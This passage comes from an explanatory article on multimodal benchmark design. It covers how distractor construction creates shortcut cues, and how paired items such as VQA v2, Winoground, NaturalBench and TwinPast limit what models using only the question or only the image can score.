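This score could have been due to unnatural edits, so Cai and colleagues kept the correct caption and one edited version of it, but made the other two distractors by editing that version instead of the original. GPT-4o now chose the first edited version 66.4% of the time and the correct caption only 17.7%. The correct caption had not changed, so most of its earlier advantage must have come from the other options being edits of it.

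### Scoring two options at a time

To remove the cue, Cai and colleagues split each question into several two-option questions, each pairing the correct caption with one distractor. Two captions overlap equally with each other, so neither is more central. A model gets credit only if it answers all the two-option questions correctly. With *M* distractors, chance accuracy falls from 1/(*M* + 1) to (1/2)ᴹ, or from 25% to 12.5% when there are three.

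| | Individual two-option questions | All parts correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.7% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o with the video | 75.7% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o without the video | 67.7% | 26.5% |
| Chance | 50.0% | 9.5% |

Without the video, GPT-4o still scored almost three times chance on the stricter measure. The captions therefore contain other clues, perhaps because some edits describe less likely actions. The model also kept 59% of its above-chance score, so the new scoring removed the central cue but left a large text shortcut.

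The scoring also requires a model to answer *M* questions per item instead of one, and a single ambiguous distractor can make it fail the whole item. This probably explains part of the drop in the human score from 89.7% to 67.9%. The questions also have to be shown separately, because a model that saw them together could pick the caption that appears in every pair.

### Whether ranking around an anchor leaves the same trace

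Ranking negatives by similarity to the target can also put the target at the centre of the options, even though nobody edits the target. Suppose three negatives each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the target and differ from it in unrelated ways. Any two negatives then have a similarity of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The target's average similarity to the other options is 0.80, while each negative's is (0.80 + 0.64 + 0.64) / 3, or about 0.69. With 24 negatives, each negative's average falls to about 0.65, which makes the target stand out more.

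This can happen whenever the builder uses the target as the anchor. Contra4 doesn't require the anchor to be the target, but its question writer could still favour the anchor. Asking what most of the scenes have in common might make the anchor more likely to be the answer, while asking which scene is most unusual might make it less likely. Panagopoulou and colleagues balanced the distribution of answers after building the dataset, but this doesn't show how often the anchor is correct. With only two inputs, similarity can't be used to identify the anchor, because each input is exactly as similar to the other.

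A builder who has recorded the anchors can count how often they are the target and compare the result with chance. An outside auditor can use two simple rules from Piercy and colleagues, who applied them to the wording of answer options in video benchmarks. One rule picks the option with the highest average similarity to the others, and the other picks the option with the lowest. Neither rule uses the video or requires training. For options that are photographs or recordings, the auditor can measure similarity by the cosine between embeddings instead of by word overlap.

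Both rules should score close to chance. On 500 items with four options, chance is 25% and the standard error is about two points, so a score of 30% or more would be a clear warning. The auditor should also run the rules on a control set with random negatives. If they score above chance only on the ranked set, the ranking is probably the cause.

Piercy and colleagues report only the best of five rules for each benchmark, which scored between 2.9 and 9.7 points above chance. Three of these rules used the length of an option or the words it shared with the question, rather than the central cue, so the figures do not show how common that cue is.

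### Remedies and their costs

Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking positives and negatives from the same source, so that a model can't distinguish human writing from a program's. One way to do this is to reuse correct answers to other questions as distractors. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) takes both the correct option and the closest distractor from the original descriptions in Charades, a collection of videos of everyday activities. Natural descriptions may be easier to tell apart than deliberate edits, but in this case Gemini's accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 71.5% with harder written distractors. Natural captions also seldom differ in exactly one attribute, so they are less useful for testing a specific skill.

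A benchmark builder could instead have a program write both captions, but someone then has to check that the positive is true as well as that the negative is false. Generating both captions the same way also doesn't remove every clue. Dönmez and colleagues filled the same sentence templates for their true and false captions, and some of the false ones were still easy to spot. For example, replacing an attribute with another from the same picture could produce a purple dog.

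The audit also recommends using several positives and negatives for each image. More negatives lower the chance level but don't remove the shortcut. Suppose a blind model prefers the true caption to any one negative 80% of the time, and the comparisons are independent. With three negatives, it prefers the true caption to all of them 51% of the time, about twice the new chance level of 25%. If all the negatives are edits of one target, they also create the central cue, because the target tends to be the caption most similar to the others.

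Crossing two attributes avoids that problem. With the options "red car on the left", "red car on the right", "blue car on the left" and "blue car on the right", each option overlaps equally with the other three. However, the item tests only two attributes, and one distractor is easier to reject because it differs from the target in both. Including several true captions also helps, because a model that has learned to reject any unusual wording will reject some of them, but people have to write or check the extra captions. Scoring several images and captions together, as Winoground does, is stricter still.

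An option-only baseline trained on the benchmark itself can reveal cues that nobody thought to look for. The Test-set Stress-Test does this with cross-validation. Similarly, Dönmez and colleagues trained BERT on the captions alone after each revision of their rules and used its accuracy to measure the remaining clues. When they replaced objects under loose rules, BERT scored about 66%. It scored about 58% when the rules allowed only replacements that suited the rest of the sentence.

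Each check requires new training and enough items to learn from, so it works better on a set of thousands of items than on one of a few hundred. The stricter rules also needed hand-made lists of which words can go together.

Some clues come from what is common in the world rather than from how a caption was edited. Dönmez and colleagues found captions about numbers of objects especially difficult to fix. Most living rooms have one sofa, so a model can reject a caption that mentions three without using the photograph. Rewording the caption won't remove this clue, so the benchmark builder needs photographs of rooms with three sofas, for which that caption is the correct answer.

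## Paired items that one modality cannot solve

Better distractors, balancing and filtering make shortcuts harder to exploit, but a stronger blind model may still exploit one. Paired items ask the same question about two images with different correct answers. If a model gets credit only for answering both correctly, pairing limits what any blind model can score.

### Why a question-only model must fail

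Suppose the question "What colour is the bus?" is paired with two photographs, one of a red bus and one of a blue bus. A deterministic model that reads only the question gives the same answer both times, because its input is the same, so it is right for at most one photograph. Across such pairs, its accuracy on individual items is at most 50%, and its pair accuracy, the share of pairs with both answers correct, is zero.

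A model that answers at random can do slightly better. If it independently answers "red" with probability p and "blue" with probability q on each item, it gets both items right with probability pq. Since p + q can't exceed 1, pq is at most 25%, and the model's expected item accuracy is still at most 50%.

The argument does not depend on what the model knows or how it was trained, so it also covers future models and models trained on the test questions. Ranking distractors by similarity sets no such limit on a blind model's accuracy. If the answer is a train, a tram is a harder distractor than a banana, but a blind model may still have some reason to prefer the train.

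The two items must be identical except for the image, and even the options must be in the same order. The proof also covers only models that don't receive the image. To block a model that doesn't receive the question, the builder needs two questions that are about the same image but have different answers. Pairing also works for yes-or-no questions, where no choice of distractors can keep a blind model below 50%.

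### What item accuracy hides

If A is a model's item accuracy, its pair accuracy can range from 2A − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to A. A model with 50% item accuracy might get one item right in every pair, which it could do without the images, or get both right in half the pairs and neither in the rest. If its mistakes on the two items were unrelated, its pair accuracy would be about A². A much lower pair accuracy suggests that the model often gives both items the same answer when the answers should differ.

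*How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025) asks models to judge two slightly different claims about the same film, one true and one false. Some models have high item accuracy because they tend to answer "False", which makes them good at rejecting false claims but poor at accepting true ones. A model that always answered "False" would get half the items right but would not get both items right in any pair.

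### Complementary images in VQA v2

Goyal and colleagues applied this idea to *VQA* on a large scale. They showed crowd workers a question, its answer and the 24 photographs that an image-recognition network rated most similar to the original one. The workers picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other people then answered the question about it. This added about 479,000 photograph-question combinations.

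Workers could find no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, sometimes because none of the 24 photographs showed the thing in question and sometimes because the answer rarely varies, as with the colour of a banana. For about 9% of questions, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as for the old one. Only about 70% of the original questions therefore have a partner with a different answer, and the rest include some of the questions that are easiest to answer from general knowledge.

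VQA v2 normally scores items separately, so pairing lowers a question-only model's score without reducing it to zero. With training sets of similar size, that score fell from 48.2% on the original dataset to 41.5% on the balanced one. The score of MCB, the best model tested, fell from 60.4% to 56.1%, so the advantage from having the image grew from 12.2 to 14.6 points.

After training on the full balanced dataset, the model HieCoAtt scored 54.6% on individual items but answered both items correctly in only 17.7% of pairs. If its mistakes had been unrelated, it would have got about 30% of pairs right. It gave the same answer to both photographs in 49.4% of pairs. HieCoAtt dates from 2016, but item and pair accuracy can be compared this way for any model.

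### Benign confounders in Hateful Memes

The task in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) is to decide whether a meme is hateful. For a hateful meme, annotators tried to make two harmless versions, called benign confounders, one with a different image and one with different text. In the paper's example, the sentence "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk becomes harmless if roses replace the skunk, or if the text becomes a plain remark about how skunks smell.

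| Input | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image only, better of two models | 52.7% |
| Text only | 62.8% |
| Image and text, best model | 69.5% |
| People | 84.7% |
| Chance | 50.0% |

The text-only model beats chance by almost 13 points because the pairing is incomplete. In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only through the combination of image and text, 20% are harmless versions with a new image, and 20% are harmless versions with new text. A further 10% are hateful through one modality alone, nearly always the text. Even if the test set includes the hateful original of every harmless version, only 40% of the memes belong to a pair with identical text. A text-only model must get half of those wrong but could get all the others right, so its maximum accuracy is 80%. Kiela and colleagues also score each meme separately, so a model gets credit even when it classifies only one meme in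 a pair correctly.

*A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) describes a later competition whose organisers added harmless memes that the model VisualBERT had misclassified. This makes the test harder, but mainly for VisualBERT and similar models.

### Two images and two captions in Winoground

A third design blocks shortcuts in both modalities at once. For *Winoground*, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had four experts write pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, and find a stock photograph to fit each caption. One pair is "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The benchmark has 400 sets of two captions and two photographs.

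This pairing also removes the problem of artefacts in edited captions. A model can't use strange wording to spot a false caption, because the same caption is true of the other photograph.

A model gives each combination of caption and image a score, s(C, I), for how well they match. Let C₀ belong with I₀, and C₁ with I₁. Thrush and colleagues calculate three results for each group:

- **Text score:** the model picks the right caption for each image, so s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁).
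- **Image score:** the model picks the right image for each caption, so s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀).
- **Group score:** all four inequalities hold.

If the four scores are random and independent, each inequality holds half the time. The two inequalities in the text score have no numbers in common, so both hold with probability ½ × ½ = 25%. The same is true of the image score. The group score requires all four inequalities to hold, but these share numbers, so their probabilities can't be multiplied. All four hold only when the two correct combinations have the two highest scores. There are six equally likely choices for the top two, and only one is right, so chance is 1/6, or 16.7%.

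A model that uses only the captions gets zero on all three. It would have to score C₀ above C₁ for one image and below it for the other, but its scores don't depend on the image. It also can't choose between two images, because it scores them equally. A model that uses only the images gets zero for the same reasons. A model that adds a caption score to an image score also gets zero, because the image score cancels out when it compares captions and the caption score cancels out when it compares images. Success therefore requires the kind of cross-modal interaction that Sim and colleagues describe.

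| Model | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| SigLIP 2-Giant | 38.8% | 17.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 69.8% |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

The CLIP row is from the original study. The row for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, is from *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025). The GPT-4.1 figure is from *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025).

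CLIP and SigLIP 2 score below chance on the image and group metrics, even though they clearly capture some information about pictures. Chance is what random scoring would achieve, and a model that consistently rates one photograph higher, whatever the caption, will do worse than that. Most of the models in the original study had a group score of zero on examples whose two photographs came from the same series.

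### Alternating answers in NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the same idea to questions, combining two images with two questions so that changing either the image or the question changes the answer. Its builders first looked for pairs of photographs whose captions CLIP or a similar model matched to the wrong photograph. They collected about 2,000 pairs from Flickr30k, and annotators discarded about 800 in which one caption fitted both photographs. ChatGPT then wrote one question with the answer "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, and another with the answers reversed. It also wrote some multiple-choice questions. The builders kept an item only if two people agreed on the answer. Flickr30k and a second image collection together yielded 7,600 English items.

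To test for shortcuts, the benchmark's builders trained GPT-3.5 on half the items without images and tested it on the other half. It did no better than chance, although the same training had raised its scores well above chance on earlier benchmarks.

The table shows the share of individual answers that were correct, questions answered correctly for both images, images with both questions answered correctly, and groups with all four answers correct. The last column shows what share of groups would have all four correct if a model's mistakes were unrelated to each other.

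| Model | Items | Both images | Both questions | All four | All four, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 14.8% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| Chance | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

LLaVA-1.5's group score is well below the figure in the last column, which fits the finding in *NaturalBench* that models often repeat an answer when the image changes. For o3, a model from 2025, the two figures are almost the same, so its drop from 86.1% to 55.1% is about what stricter scoring would produce without repeated answers. o3 may still repeat some answers. Some groups are harder than others, which raises the group score and could hide a little repetition.

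Chance for all four answers is (½)⁴, or 6.3%, rather than Winoground's 16.7%, because a model answers each question separately.

### Identical endings in TwinPast

Video allows another shortcut, because the last few frames may show the answer to a question about the past. In *TwinPast*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 400 questions on past events from two existing benchmarks and found that the last three or four frames were enough to answer 32% of them.

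Their own benchmark has 350 pairs of videos with different earlier events but the same ending, question and options. They selected or composed the earlier parts from existing video datasets, added a shared ending that was visually consistent with both, and had people review every pair. As with the two buses, a deterministic model that uses only the ending and the text gives both videos the same answer, so it scores zero on pairs.

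| Model and input | Items | Pairs | Pairs with two different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLM-online, streaming | 40.9% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, up to 64 frames | 60.0% | 34.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime, streaming | 71.3% | 49.1% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, complete video | 95.1% | 91.4% | 93.7% |
| Random guessing | – | 17.8% | 59.6% |

With only four recent frames, Qwen3-VL-8B got no pairs right and DeepSeek-Flash got 3.1%. A model can score slightly above zero when its answers vary from run to run. Yang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the share of pairs in which the model swaps the two videos' answers, since random variation should produce swaps as often as correct pairs.

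The last column helps explain the failures. VideoLLM-online hardly ever gives two different answers, so its item accuracy of 40.9% is almost no evidence that it uses the earlier events. The Qwen realtime model gives different answers for 57.1% of pairs, and when it does, both are right 86% of the time, so it mainly fails by not distinguishing the two histories. People got 88.3% of pairs right when they could replay the videos and 65.4% when they could watch only once, which puts Gemini 4 Argon slightly ahead of people with replay.

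A model that solves a pair must have used something that differs between the videos, but that could be an irrelevant detail such as the background. To check this, Yang and colleagues took a smaller set balanced across the tasks and masked the parts of the picture that contained the evidence. Pair accuracy for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash fell from 82.9% to 12.0%. Masking an equal area elsewhere changed the results by at most 3.4 points in any of 23 setups.

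### Breaking the image match in RETINA

In some retrieval benchmarks, a system can do well using only the image. Knowledge-based visual question benchmarks give a system a photograph and a question, and it has to find the Wikipedia article that contains the answer. *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) points out that the photograph in existing benchmarks shows the subject of the target article, so a system can find the article by matching the photograph to the article's own picture. On one such benchmark, EVQA, the MuKA retriever kept nearly 90% of its performance without the question.

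In the RETINA benchmark, the photograph shows something related to the target article's subject. For example, the target might be the article on the Pennine Cycleway, while the photograph shows Scammonden Reservoir, whose dam the route crosses. The question asks which cycling path crosses the dam of "this reservoir" and adds a detail to narrow the answer. Matching the photograph alone leads to the wrong article, the one on the reservoir.

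A language model lists people, places and things connected to an article's subject. The pipeline picks one for the photograph and another for the extra detail, and the model writes a question that doesn't name what the photograph shows. The dataset has 120,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions.

MuKA ranked the right article in its top five for 64.9% of queries on EVQA. On RETINA, it did so for 20.8% of queries when the article also appeared in the training data and 8.6% when the article was new. Its first result was more often an article about the thing in the photograph than the correct article.

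RETINA blocks only this direct match between the photograph and the article's main picture. The photograph still narrows the search, because relatively few articles mention Scammonden Reservoir. Lee and colleagues built a second retriever, MIMIR, that stores pictures of related things with each article. It found 43.2% and 36.9% of the RETINA articles, and its performance fell by only about half without the question.

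RETINA tries to block text-only shortcuts by filtering questions rather than by construction. Lee and colleagues paraphrased the questions and removed any for which a keyword search found the source article in its top five results. They then had people select test questions that needed both the photograph and the text and had one answer. Of the questions reviewed, 29% passed and about 15% were rejected because people could answer them without the photograph. The training set did not go through this selection, so it probably contains a similar share of questions that can be answered without the photograph.

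A benchmark builder could guarantee that neither the question nor the photograph alone identifies the target article by adding two items. One would ask the same question about a photograph of another reservoir, and the other would ask a different question about the original photograph. Each would have a different target article from the original item.

### The cost of finding pairs

Good pairs take a lot of work to make. The Hateful Memes annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each of the 10,000 final memes, or about 4,500 hours in total. Thrush and colleagues acknowledge that expert writing is slow and that their dataset of 400 groups is small. At that size, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

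Automation has made larger collections possible. Minimal Video Pairs, which *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes, has 55,000 questions about nearly identical videos with different answers. The best model in that report scored 40.2%, against 92.9% for people and 25% for chance. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) confirms that the benchmark's main score counts a pair only when both answers are right. The audit by Udandarao and colleagues lists an even larger set, EqBen-Video, with 243,099 items that test matching in both directions. People still have to check the answers, because a model might solve a pair with one modality if both correct answers are the same.

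### Items that are hard for other reasons

A model may fail a paired item even if it is good at combining modalities. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) found that 38 of the 400 groups depend on something small, blurry or otherwise hard to see. CLIP's group score on these was zero. Other groups have captions that fit both photographs when judged separately, or require unrelated knowledge, such as the French words for hot and cold. Only 171 groups had none of the features the paper tagged.

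In an easier test, models searched all 800 Winoground photographs for the one that fitted a caption. CLIP ranked the correct photograph in its top ten 81.3% of the time, but LXMERT, an older model, did so only 26.5% of the time. LXMERT's low Winoground score is therefore weak evidence that it has trouble with word order in particular, because the model struggles to match these photographs and captions in general.

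These problems don't explain most of the failures. On the 171 untagged groups, SigLIP 2-Giant's group score was 15.2%, barely higher than its 13.3% on the full set and still below chance. The objection also applies only to low scores, since weak visual perception can make an otherwise capable model fail but can't help a model pass without using the image.

### Whether group scoring is too strict

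Zhu and colleagues argue that Winoground's group score underestimates models' abilities. Suppose a model scores the two correct image-caption pairs 0.30 and 0.28, and the two wrong pairs 0.29 and 0.20. It fails because 0.28 is lower than 0.29. But if each caption had to be matched to exactly one image, the model could choose the matching with the higher total score. It would choose correctly, because the correct matching totals 0.58 and the wrong one 0.49.

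An alternative metric, the group matching score, gives credit whenever the correct matching has the highest total. Switching to it raises GPT-4.1's score on Winoground from 69.8% to 91.4%, and that of SigLIP-B16, a much smaller model, from 10.3% to 67.0%. Part of the increase comes from an easier test, because there are only two possible matchings and random guessing scores 50% instead of 16.7%. For larger groups of k images and k captions, random guessing scores (k − 1)!/(2k − 1)! under the old metric and 1/k! under the new one.

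Scores are still higher under the new rule after correcting for chance. GPT-4.1 gets 64% of the way from chance to a perfect score under the old rule and 83% under the new one. SigLIP-B16 goes from below chance to 34% of the way, so its scores contained useful information that the group score did not capture. The new score also still protects against shortcuts. If a model only adds a caption score to an image score, both matchings have the same total, so the model gets no credit.

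The two scores measure different abilities, though. Someone who asks about a single photograph doesn't supply a second one with the opposite answer. In a similar adjustment, *NaturalBench* sets GPT-4o's decision threshold separately for each group so that the model gives each answer twice, which raises its group accuracy from 40.5% to 75.6%. The paper notes that this departs from the original task of answering one question about one image.

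GPT-4.1's 91.4% isn't directly comparable with the human score of 85.5%, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as surpassing human performance, because the people judged one image and one caption at a time and couldn't use the matching rule. Thrush and colleagues expected people to score much higher if they saw both images and both captions together. A benchmark builder can report scores with and without the matching rule, each with its own chance level.

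### Pairs and ranked negatives compared

| | Paired items | Similarity-ranked negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a question-only model | No pairs if it is deterministic, at most 25% if it guesses | None |
| Condition for the limit | Different answers for each pair, scored together | – |
| Main work | Finding a second image and checking both answers | Ranking candidates and removing false negatives |
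| Scale | From 350 reviewed pairs in TwinPast to 243,099 items in EqBen-Video | 174,000 training items in Contra4 |
| Main gap | Questions with no natural partner | Clues that the ranking leaves or creates |

Choosing similar items works well with requiring a different answer for each. Goyal and colleagues used similarity to find candidate photographs, and *NaturalBench* used a model's matching errors. In both cases, similarity made the pairs difficult, and the different answers blocked the shortcut.

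Pairing can also strengthen a task like Contra4's, where a model chooses between inputs. Suppose the question is "Which scene is louder?" and one option is a recording of a busy street. The builder could pair the recording with a video of a library in one item and a video of a building site in another, keeping the recording in the same position. A deterministic model that receives only the recording must make the same choice in both items, so it can't get both right.
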